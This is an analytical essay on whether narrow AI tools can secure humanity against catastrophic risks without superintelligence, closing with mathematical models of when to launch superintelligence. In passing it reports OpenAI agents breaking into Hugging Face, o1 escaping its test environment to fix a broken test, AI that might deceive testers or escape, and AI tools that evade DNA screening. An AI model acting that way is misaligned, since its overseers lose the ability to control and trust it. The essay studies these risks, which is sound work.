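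Volcanologists face a similar shortage of examples, since most volcanoes rarely erupt. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Alberto Ardid and colleagues trained a model on seismic records from 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes, then tested it on volcanoes it had not seen. It forecast eruptions about as accurately as models trained on the target volcano, and better than a benchmark based on the strength of the shaking. Such forecasts could help observatories decide when to evacuate a town. None of the 41 eruptions was a supereruption, because the last one happened more than 20,000 years ago, before seismometers existed.

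Nobody can stop a volcanic eruption, so defence against a very large one means surviving it. The main threat would be crop failure, because particles high in the atmosphere would block sunlight, and the world's grain stocks would last only months. People would need stored food, crops that tolerate cold and governments willing to keep exporting food. Nobody has measured how much AI would help with any of these after such a disaster.

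### Nuclear war

No country can reliably shoot down a large nuclear attack, so governments try to prevent one by deterring rivals, verifying agreements and avoiding launches in response to false alarms.

AI is useful for searching satellite images. In a 2017 study at the University of Missouri, a neural network helped analysts look for missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of China. It cut the search from 60 hours to 42 minutes and was about as accurate as a human search. But those were large anti-aircraft sites with a distinctive layout. A nuclear warhead can be stored inside any guarded building, and counting warheads requires inspectors whom the host government agrees to admit. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, so there is no such agreement for AI to help verify.

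Physical limits also make secret tests harder to detect. A 2025 study at Los Alamos National Laboratory used an advanced signal detector, though not a general AI system, to look for a small underground explosion. The detector found the explosion 97% of the time in normal conditions, but 37% when signals from a nearby earthquake overlapped with those from the explosion.

Early warning is harder to assess because governments keep the systems secret, and there appears to be no public test of AI in this role. The danger of false alarms is well documented. In 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

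More accurate software would help, but real attacks are so rare that its alarms would still deserve limited trust. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly reports 0.1% of them as attacks, while a real attack comes once in a thousand years. It will raise about one false alarm a year, so any alarm has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, 99% of alarms will still be false, and an officer who has learned to trust the better system may be more likely to believe the next alarm.

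AI that speeds up decisions about nuclear weapons could be worse than no AI. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a leader only minutes to decide how to respond. Faster analysis could give the leader more of that time to think, but a government that believes its rival can decide and strike faster may delegate more of its decisions to machines. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can easily verify that the other is complying.

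General language models have performed poorly as crisis advisers in experiments. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported setting three leading models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. The study had no human players for comparison, and models may act differently when a war is recognisably a game, so the percentage doesn't predict what would happen in a real crisis. The result is still a good reason to keep such systems away from launch decisions.

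### Cyber attack

AI comes closest to doing the whole job in cyber defence, where it can find a flaw in a program, write the repair and test it without needing a factory or spacecraft. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Organisers planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched for them without human help. Together the systems found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

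The teams combined conventional testing tools with general language models from the leading AI companies, so their systems were not purely narrow. General models used alone have since become more capable. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. The model's skill at finding flaws comes largely from general abilities in coding and reasoning, so a society that gave up the most advanced general models would lose some of its best cyber defence. It would also face fewer attackers like OpenAI's agents, which used similar abilities when they broke into Hugging Face.

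The slowest step is often installing the fix. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017. Two months later the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Many organisations run old equipment that they can't update or are afraid to switch off. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to learn where the flaw was. If AI lets both sides find flaws faster, organisations that take two months to update will be in greater danger.

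### When attackers can use the same tools

Giving up general AI would not remove every dangerous system, because some narrow tools can also help attackers. The problem is most serious in biology, where the same program can help someone design a medicine or a toxin.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA suppliers' screening software often failed to recognise. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. They warned the suppliers before publishing and helped update the software, but it still missed about 3% of the designs judged most likely to keep their harmful function. The study shows that a defence built for natural sequences can become outdated when design tools improve, though the team did not estimate how many people could turn such a design into a weapon.

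Developers can make a tool harder to misuse by limiting what it learns. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of many species, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Someone with enough skill might still add the data later. The exclusion also makes the model less useful for designing vaccines against those viruses, which is the field where narrow AI might do the most good.

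Tools used against other hazards can also be misused, though the problem is milder. Software that helps inspectors find missile launchers can also help a general plan a first strike. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a spacecraft able to push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Weather forecasting has much less potential for misuse, which is one reason governments can share it freely.

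### Which obstacles intelligence could remove

In the table, "greater general intelligence" means a system much more capable than today's that advises people and writes software but does not run factories or governments. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested such a system.

| Hazard | AI contribution | Remaining bottleneck | Would greater general intelligence remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
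| Asteroids and comets | Finds faint objects and filters out false candidates | Telescope coverage and a deflection spacecraft that is ready to launch | Only partly: it could speed up mission design, but governments would still have to pay for the hardware in advance |
| Pandemics | Predicts flu strains and protein shapes, designs antibodies | Sampling, safety trials, manufacture and distribution | Partly: it might find drugs that are easier to make and test, but could not make people fund or accept them |
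| Volcanic eruptions | Improves short-term eruption forecasts | Food supply after a very large eruption | Partly: it might find better ways to grow food without much sunlight, but someone would have to build them beforehand |
| Climate extremes | Forecasts storms and monsoons earlier and more accurately | Buildings, shelters, evacuation and continued emissions | Mostly no |
| Nuclear war | Searches satellite images and may reduce false alarms | Distrust between governments and very short decision times | No, unless leaders followed its advice |
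| Cyber attack | Finds and repairs software flaws | Installing repairs on old or essential systems | Largely, if owners gave it access, but attackers would gain from the same abilities |

On Ord's estimates, the pandemic row matters far more than any other because engineered pandemics make up so much of the background risk, but it is also the least certain row. Safety trials take months partly because researchers have to wait to see how a vaccine affects the volunteers. A system that could predict side effects accurately might shorten that wait, but regulators would need years of successful predictions before they trusted it with a vaccine for billions of healthy people.

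An AI that controlled laboratories and factories could remove more of these obstacles. It might build spare vaccine plants or a fleet of deflection spacecraft if someone gave it the materials and the authority. Governments could already order both with existing technology.

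## Whether protection requires general superintelligence

A society that refused to build superintelligence could still use AI for much more than hurricane forecasts and telescope software. An AI system can be "narrow" in its domain, its autonomy or its capability, and a society could choose one of these limits without the others. A system with a limited domain might be able to analyse proteins but not contracts. A system with limited autonomy answers questions but takes no action by itself. A system with limited capability does its work no better than a competent person.

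| System | Domain | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | One task, predicting molecular structures | None | Far better than any person at that task |
| General chatbot | Nearly any subject | Low: it replies, then waits for the next question | Uneven, but expert-level on many written tasks |
| Autonomous research agent | Broad | High: it plans, runs code and reacts to the results | Uneven, with failures on some tasks that experienced researchers can finish |
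| Comprehensive AI Services | Nearly everything together, though each service does one job | Low for most services, with agents optional | Superintelligent |
| Scientist AI | Any field of knowledge | None, if the design works | No intended upper limit |

The last two rows of the table are proposals, described as their designers intend them to work. Both restrict autonomy but leave capability almost unrestricted. If they worked, they could far exceed people in nearly all cognitive domains, so a society that used them would have superintelligence without a superintelligent *agent*, a system that pursues goals in the world over long periods. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether protection requires such an agent.

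### Two designs without a superintelligent agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future in which developers automate one task after another, including those in AI research, until there are AI services for nearly everything. Together these Comprehensive AI Services would amount to general intelligence, although each would do a bounded job. In one of his examples, a translation service could use superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but its work would begin with one text and end with another. It would gain nothing from seizing computers or avoiding shutdown, and training it for efficiency would discourage it from spending effort on anything but translation.

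If a new threat appeared, people would use a development service to build a tool to counter it. Drexler accepts that bad actors could misuse the services and that somebody could use them to build a dangerous agent. He also thinks researchers need to study when a large collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and the other would use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The training would have a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate.

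A predictor can still influence events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose might persuade her supporters to stay home. Bengio and colleagues would ask the AI to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect. This removes any reason for the AI to make a forecast come true, but people who plan to act on the forecast also need to know what will happen once others have read it.

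"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025) proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. The risk allowed per action would have to be extremely low. If agents took ten million actions a year and each action carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, catastrophe would be almost certain within the year. The guardrail would therefore have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately, and human forecasts are least reliable in that range. The paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether an AI's estimates would be more accurate.

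### Unforeseen hazards and fast attacks

One argument for general superintelligence is that nobody can build a specialised defence against a hazard that nobody has thought of. Ord put the risk from unforeseen or uncertain hazards at 3.3% this century. If narrow tools removed every other risk, this one would remain at about one in 3,000 a year, which is some 3,000 times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a million years. Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* that writing special software for every useful task would take so long that some of the tasks would change before the programmers finished. Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

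But people can prepare for some surprises without knowing what they will be. Stored food would help after any disaster that ruined harvests, and air filters can trap viruses that nobody has designed yet. Drexler's development services would also shorten the wait for a new tool. None of this would help against a hazard that struck before anyone understood it, but a superintelligence might miss that hazard too. A superintelligence would also speed up the research that produces new hazards. The argument does show that a fixed set of narrow tools can't provide existential security. Humanity has to keep some general ability to investigate new problems, which scientists already provide.

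Attacks may also move faster than people can respond. If a program can detect and block a computer intrusion in one second, but a person takes ten minutes to approve the block, the defence becomes about 600 times slower. If infections in an epidemic double every three days, a committee that takes a week to decide will face about five times as many infections as when it began.

Fast action requires autonomy, but often only in a small domain. DART steered itself into its target partly because radio signals took more than half a minute to reach it, and steering itself did not require general intelligence. Drexler expects people to hand over fast tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields to AI but to keep strategic decisions, where speed usually matters less and advisers can lay out the options. Nuclear war is an exception, because a leader may have only minutes to decide. Governments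 could give leaders more time by agreeing to take missiles off alert, which seems safer than letting a machine decide.

### Tools for cooperation

Lasting safety seems to require governments that distrust one another to cooperate, which they have a poor record of doing. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that targeted AI tools could improve forecasting and coordination. Better forecasts of new technologies would give governments more time to prepare. If a forecasting system had a long record of success, rival governments might also trust the same predictions.

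Negotiation software could explore many more possible agreements than diplomats have time for, and could use each side's private information without revealing it. For example, one government might accept any shared limit of at least 300 warheads, while its rival might accept any limit up to 500. If each hides its position and holds out for better terms, the talks may fail even though a limit of 400 would suit both. A program that both trusted could take their numbers in confidence and propose 400. Each government would still be tempted to enter a false number to get a better deal, so the program would make honesty safer but wouldn't guarantee it.

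An AI inspector could search a weapons site and report only whether the host country was obeying the treaty, without revealing other secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspector's software, but that might be easier than admitting a rival's officers.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that coordination tools could be dangerous. A small group might use them to gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or commit humanity to a choice before it knew enough to choose well.

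They also don't claim that targeted tools make superintelligence unnecessary. They expect broad AI progress to make many of the tools possible, and they prioritise automating AI safety research. They recommend developing protective applications sooner. They think this might speed up popular commercial tools by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. A small gain could still change the order of events. If AI that can design pathogens is due in March and reliable screening of DNA orders is due in September, speeding up the screening by eight months would make it ready in January, before the AI arrives.

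A superintelligence might find agreements that these tools would miss, but a government that wants something its rival has may reject them all. Forcing that government to accept one would again raise the problem of who controls the protector.

### Countering a hostile superintelligence

Of the arguments that protection requires general superintelligence, the hardest to rebut by pointing to narrow tools is that only a superintelligence could stop a hostile one. This argument assumes that someone builds the hostile system, so it can't show that humanity would need superintelligence if nobody built one. It is much stronger if careful developers can refrain from building superintelligence but can't prevent reckless developers from doing so.

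Drexler thinks a well-prepared world could live alongside hostile superintelligent agents. AI services would compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others defences, with the simulations biased in the attackers' favour. Governments would then build the successful defences with a wide margin of safety and watch for anyone acquiring the physical means to attack. Drexler points out that Bostrom's "superpowers" are relative, so a system that is brilliant at hacking has no decisive advantage over defenders who are just as brilliant and have far more computers.

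This plan doesn't need an all-powerful guardian, but its security services are superintelligent, so it is little help to someone who wants to stop at today's level of capability. It also requires extensive surveillance, and Drexler leaves open what laws and institutions would govern it.

Without superintelligence, defenders would have to rely on other advantages. A hostile AI needs chips and electricity, so governments could shut down the data centres it was using if they found them in time. Defenders could also use software with mathematical proofs of security, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code has been proved to behave as its specification says. Even a superintelligence could not exploit an error that the proof rules out, but it could still bribe an administrator or find a flaw in the hardware.

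### Why tools might become agents

Even if tools could protect humanity, people might still want agents, which Branwen argues will be more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument is that people slow a process down. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. As the software improves, a company gains more by removing the person. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first people chose most of the moves, and later they picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

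Competition of this kind matters less for some protective work. Moderna's Covid vaccine took 342 days, so an extra day of human review would have added only about 0.3%, and a country that insisted on it would have lost very little.

Branwen supports the claim about intelligence with the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions.

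The last point is true only of agents that have learned when to hold back, and it is about performance, not safety. Many of Branwen's other examples concern choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely within a board game. These examples show that software works better when it can make choices, but not that it needs freedom to act in the outside world.

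A short forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, describes another route. A user asks an AI planning tool for the most efficient way to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the work. The user can refuse, but may well agree after following a hundred good recommendations.

Developers might also create agents without meaning to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that training a system to complete hard tasks makes it resourceful. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid that kind of training, so the example doesn't show that their design would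 fail.

### Whether research needs agents

If non-agentic AI could do research as well as agents, a society could forgo autonomous AI and keep most of the scientific benefit. Non-agentic systems have done well on problems that scientists could turn into predictions, though people chose the problems and did the experiments. AlphaFold's lead developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2020, MIT researchers trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which molecules would stop bacteria from growing. They used it to search a library of about 6,000 compounds and found halicin, which killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory.

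Autonomy helps more when a computer can test each idea immediately. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, language models propose programs, and the system scores them automatically and improves the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. The search would have been impractical if a person had needed to approve every attempt.

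Leading AI companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of agents, which suggests that agents save them labour. But no controlled study seems to have compared agents with equally capable systems that only give advice.

A simplified example can show the benefit of choosing experiments well, separately from the benefit of autonomy. Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 1,000 units. Scientists who test doses at random will need roughly 1,000 tests to find that dose to within about one unit, but only about ten if they always test the middle of the remaining range.

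Branwen counts savings like this among the advantages of agents, but a system that only answers questions could choose the next dose for a technician to administer. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can guide the design of experiments. The system could compare what rival theories predict for each possible experiment, and scientists could run the one that would best distinguish them. Nearly all the reduction in the number of tests comes from choosing them well, while autonomy saves time between tests. That time hardly matters in biology when each test takes days, but it matters a great deal in software when each test takes a second. AI research is largely software work, so agents probably have their greatest advantage in the field where losing control of them would be most dangerous.

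### Where to stop

Restricting AI to narrow domains has become harder to justify, because general models now beat many specialised ones. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that, with careful prompting, GPT-4 beat Google's specialised medical model, Med-PaLM 2, on a standard set of nine medical tests. Specialised systems still do very well on problems such as predicting protein structures and hurricane tracks, where the important data are not text.

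A general model doesn't have to be autonomous, but others can add autonomy later. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that let the model set itself tasks and work through them in a loop. Auto-GPT was unreliable, but it turned a chatbot into a simple agent without changing the model, so a regulator who examined only the model would have missed the added autonomy.

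In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that nobody should build an AI system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence until they can guarantee its safety. He thinks systems with two of these properties need careful management, and he worries least about those with only one. Tools can be dangerous too in his view, but he likens them to a chainsaw and systems with all three properties to a pet tiger. He thinks developers could still combine several limited systems into a general and highly capable one, as long as people could monitor and understand how the parts worked together.

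For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants a numerical estimate of the probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Ideally, a developer would prove mathematically that people could always switch the system off. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

Keep The Future Human also proposes limiting computation, because regulators can measure it more easily than autonomy. Governments would track the computing power that AI systems use, enforce hard caps through law and hardware, and impose strict liability on developers of highly autonomous and general systems.

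Computation is an imperfect measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. O'Neill and colleagues, who also prefer tools to agents, report that the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical problem halves in size every three months. If the computation required fell at the same rate, a system that needs 256 times the permitted amount today would fall within a fixed cap in two years, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

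Aguirre thought AI tools would probably be manageable if they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 could write code, coordinate and act for days without instructions, so developers may already be close to that limit.

### An asteroid, a pathogen and a rival

Suppose astronomers discover that an asteroid will hit Earth in twenty years. Existing software can calculate its orbit, and engineers know how to push it. If each deflection mission has an 80% chance of success, the chance that three independent missions all fail is 0.8%. A shared design fault could defeat all three, so governments would be wise to use a different spacecraft design for each. A superintelligent adviser might improve each mission, but governments could also reduce the risk by paying for more missions. Narrow AI is enough in this case, though superintelligence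 would matter much more if the warning were very short.

An engineered pathogen of unknown design is harder to defend against. If it spread without symptoms and infections doubled every week, one case would become about a billion in thirty weeks. If sewage monitoring for any rapidly spreading genetic sequence could detect it at 10,000 infections, the warning would come after about thirteen weeks. Masks and air filters would then help even before anyone understood the pathogen. If each infected person would normally infect three others and these measures prevented 70% of transmission, each would infect an average of 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink.

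People who were already infected would still need a treatment. A broad and very capable AI could be extremely valuable in finding one, because the pathogen might resemble nothing in a specialised tool's training data. But the AI would not need to act autonomously, since scientists could make and test the drugs it suggested. The case for superhuman capability is therefore stronger than the case for autonomy.

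Removing an AI's autonomy makes people less likely to lose control of it, but does little to stop someone with access to it from using it to design such a pathogen. Aguirre accepts that governments would therefore have to restrict the release of powerful tools. Forethought recommends AI systems that screen requests for synthetic DNA, which could stop some attackers before they made a virus. A state laboratory with its own equipment could avoid the screening.

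Narrow tools look weakest against a rival state's superintelligence. If the rival already controls one and intends to attack, secure software might delay the attack, but it probably would not defeat an opponent that could keep inventing new weapons. The threatened state would want a superintelligence of its own. By then it would be too late to start on Drexler's defences, which must be prepared before the attacker is ready.

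The choice is different before either country has built a superintelligence. Aguirre argues that if the United States and China raced to build one, the winner would simply be the first to lose control to it. He wants the American government to fund an Apollo-style programme for secure chips, verified software and AI-assisted science instead. His argument is persuasive if neither country could control a superintelligence, but if one of them could, a country that held back might end up at its rival's mercy.

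AI-assisted inspections might prevent that situation. Suppose both governments would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but each would build its own if it thought the other was more than 20% likely to do so. Inspections that lowered both governments' estimates from 50% to 10% would keep either from building it. If the inspections lowered the estimates only to 30%, both governments would still build it.

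## How long to wait: models of the best time to build superintelligence

Several writers have built simple mathematical models of when people should build superintelligence, if they build it at all. The models weigh the background risk of waiting longer against the value of more safety research. The best date ranges from today to several centuries from now, depending on a few inputs that nobody has measured well.

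### Balancing two kinds of risk

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that humanity can schedule. Humanity secures its future only if it survives until the launch and the launch then goes well. Let λ be the background hazard rate, and let r be the chance that a launch at time t would cause an existential catastrophe. The chance of success is then

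S = e^(−λt) × (1 − r)

Suppose safety research cuts r by a constant proportion δ each year, so that r = r₀e^(−δt), where r₀ is the risk of launching today. Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about δr. It also costs about λ(1 − r), because a background catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as δr is the larger of the two. They are equal, and the chance of success is highest, when

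r = λ ÷ (λ + δ)

The starting risk r₀ does not appear in this formula. It affects how long humanity should wait, but not how much risk it should accept in the end.

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and launch risk falling by 10% a year, the acceptable launch risk is about 1%. If a launch today would carry a 10% risk, reaching 1% takes about 23 years, and the chance of success rises from 90% to about 97%. Most of that gain comes in the first ten years, which bring the chance to 95%. The chance of success stays above 90% for any wait of up to about 105 years, so a society unsure of the best date would do better to launch too late than too early.

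The table gives the best launch for other values, again starting from a 10% risk.

| Background risk per year | Launch risk falls by 10% a year | Launch risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (tightest bound on natural hazards) | Wait 91 years, launch at 1 in 87,000, success 99.99% | Wait 677 years, launch at 1 in 8,700, success 99.9% |
| 0.01% | Wait 46 years, launch at 0.1%, success 99.4% | Wait 231 years, launch at 1%, success 97% |
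| 0.1% | Wait 23 years, launch at 1%, success 97% | Wait 9.5 years, launch at 9%, success just over 90% |
| 1% | Wait 1 year, launch at 9%, success just over 90% | Launch at once, success 90% |

If natural hazards were the only background risk, humanity could wait for a nearly perfect system. But most estimates that include human-made hazards fall between the second and third rows. In the third row, slow safety progress makes waiting almost pointless, because a delay of nine and a half years raises the chance of success by only 0.05 percentage points. In the second row, equally slow progress justifies a wait of more than two centuries.

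Nobody has measured δ. A rate of 10% a year means that the risk halves about every seven years, which would be fast progress on a problem that researchers cannot yet study in its final form. The risk could also rise temporarily if developers found more powerful designs that were harder to control.

### When the rates change

Binder's model implies that if safety research makes no progress, humanity should launch superintelligence immediately, even at a 99% risk of catastrophe. A constant background hazard would otherwise make extinction certain eventually, so a 1% chance of lasting safety is better than none.

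This conclusion depends on the assumption that only superintelligence can lower the background risk. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 0.08% a year and better institutions reduce it by 1% of its value each year. Humanity then has a 92% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence, so a launch with a 10% risk would be worse than never launching.

The background risk could also increase. Suppose it is 0.01% a year for the next twenty years, then jumps to 0.5% because engineering a pathogen has become cheap. If the launch risk starts at 10% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, humanity should launch just before the jump, when the launch risk is about 1.4%. Someone who assumed the background risk would stay at today's level would wait 46 years, the last 26 of them at the higher background risk.

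Progress in safety may be uneven too. If researchers need twenty years to develop a method that cuts the launch risk from 10% to 1%, the first nineteen years will look wasted. Yet with a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting for the method raises the chance of success from 90% to 97%. A slow year in safety research is therefore only weak evidence that further waiting is useless.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low. This rule of thumb is a reasonable first guess, because research has more to remove when the risk is large, but the decision depends on how fast the AI risk is falling. Even a 30% AI risk is no reason to wait if nothing is reducing it. If a 2% risk is falling by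 a tenth each year, however, waiting is worthwhile, because a year's delay removes 0.2 percentage points of AI risk and adds less than 0.1 points of background risk on Ord's figures.

McAleese recommends actions that help regardless of the timeline, such as safety research, AI governance and differential technology development. In Binder's terms, these raise δ or lower λ. Both changes improve humanity's chances and reduce the launch risk it should accept.

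### A government that fears for itself

A government deciding when to launch superintelligence may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A state that faces a serious threat of nuclear war might put its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, even in fairly peaceful times. If the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year, the state would accept a risk of about 9%. If that risk starts at 10%, the state would wait one year, while the best wait for humanity as a whole would be 23 years.

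Binder concludes that publishing safety research can do harm by prompting an earlier launch. Suppose a new technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%, which is low enough to give the threatened government a reason to launch but still far too high for humanity. If the government would otherwise have launched three years later at 9%, publishing the technique has made everyone slightly safer. But if those three years would have produced a treaty and a much longer wait, publication has made the outcome worse.

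The example also suggests that governments could delay the launch of superintelligence by making one another feel safer. Halving the threatened state's yearly risk to 0.5% would reduce the launch risk it accepts from 9% to just under 5% and lengthen its wait to more than seven years.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

Bostrom has given two very different answers to the question of delay because he counted different people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered everyone who could ever live. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. A delay therefore loses only a small fraction of the possible future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the future could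 last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

Waiting that long would not be worthwhile in practice, because background risk accumulates during the wait. At 0.08% a year, that risk cancels a one-percentage-point improvement in about twelve years. Even at the tightest bound on natural risk, it does so in roughly 8,700 years. The 2003 argument therefore supports waiting only while the wait lowers total risk, which is Binder's condition.

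The 2003 paper already accepted that speed matters more to someone who counts only existing people, since many of them will die before a long delay ends. Bostrom developed this "person-affecting" case in his 2026 paper and left the analysis for future generations to later work. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligent medicine, their yearly chance of dying might fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which would give them about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

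(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can wait for a safer system, the acceptable risk is much lower. If m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance afterwards, Bostrom's best launch comes when

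r = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + δ)

This is almost the same as Binder's formula, but with an individual's chance of dying in place of humanity's. That substitution accounts for most of the difference between the two models. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly risk of 2.5%, about thirty times the background risk that Ord's estimates imply. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 19% in Bostrom's model, compared with about 1% in Binder's main example.

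### How Bostrom's answer changes

Bostrom then adds preferences that people might have about their own futures, such as a discount rate, which gives later years less weight. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years expected today count for about 18. On those figures, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure assumes that people value a year in the distant future as much as the next one.

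A better quality of life after the launch favours launching sooner. So does impatience, if life afterwards would be good enough, because waiting postpones the better years. Diminishing returns, where each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, make people more cautious. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for a starting risk of 50%. Each column adds an assumption to the previous one.

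| Yearly fall in launch risk | Life expectancy only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns to extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

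The assumptions about preferences can change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting a generation if safety improves slowly. They hardly matter if it improves quickly, because a large reduction in risk is then worth waiting a few years for, whatever people's preferences.

A launch after a short wait can still be dangerous. In the version of the model that includes every assumption, if the starting risk is 50% and safety improves by 10% a year, the launch has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

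Medical progress without superintelligence would lengthen the optimal wait, because existing people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that reduces age-related decline by 90%. Fifty years of waiting would then carry about the same risk of death as ten years do now. Some readers objected that he explores this possibility without estimating how likely it is. If narrow AI could extend life substantially, the choice between a dangerous launch and ordinary ageing would leave out a better option.

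### Quickly to capability, then a pause

In the models so far, researchers improve safety at the same rate whether or not a superintelligence exists to study. Bostrom thinks they would learn much faster once they had the real system and could test it under controlled conditions. He therefore separates the time it takes to develop the system from a deliberate pause before deploying it widely.

In his scenarios, safety research during the pause starts fast, then slows. Risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% over the following year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A system with a 20% risk at the start of the pause would have a 14% risk after four months and 10% after sixteen, but the next five years would reduce it only to 8%.

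For existing people, the best pause is often short. If superintelligence were available now with a 20% risk, they would do best to pause for about 1.3 years. If it were ten years away, they would still gain by skipping those ten years, were that possible, and then pausing. Bostrom summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Counting future generations reverses the first half of that advice, even with Bostrom's own rates. Suppose the starting risk is 20%, the background risk is 0.08% a year, and safety improves by 5% a year during the ten years of development. Skipping those ten years and pausing for 1.3 years gives about an 89% chance of success. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years raises it to about 93%. A longer pause would raise it slightly more.

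The second half of the advice still holds after the change. A pause once the system exists is valuable in both calculations, because research reduces the risk most quickly then. But Bostrom assumed these rates of risk reduction, and early access would be less useful if the system could deceive the researchers testing it or escape during the tests. The model also assumes that the only downside of hurrying to build the system is the lost years of research. If a hurried developer also cut corners on security, the starting risk would be higher.

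### Jones on growth and safety spending

Bostrom and Binder treat catastrophe as a one-off risk of launching AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones instead considers AI that is dangerous for as long as it runs. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary for readers without an economics background, describes this AI as a technology that people can switch on for a chosen time and then shut down. While it is on, consumption grows unusually fast but everyone faces an added yearly risk of extinction, and both effects end when it is shut down.

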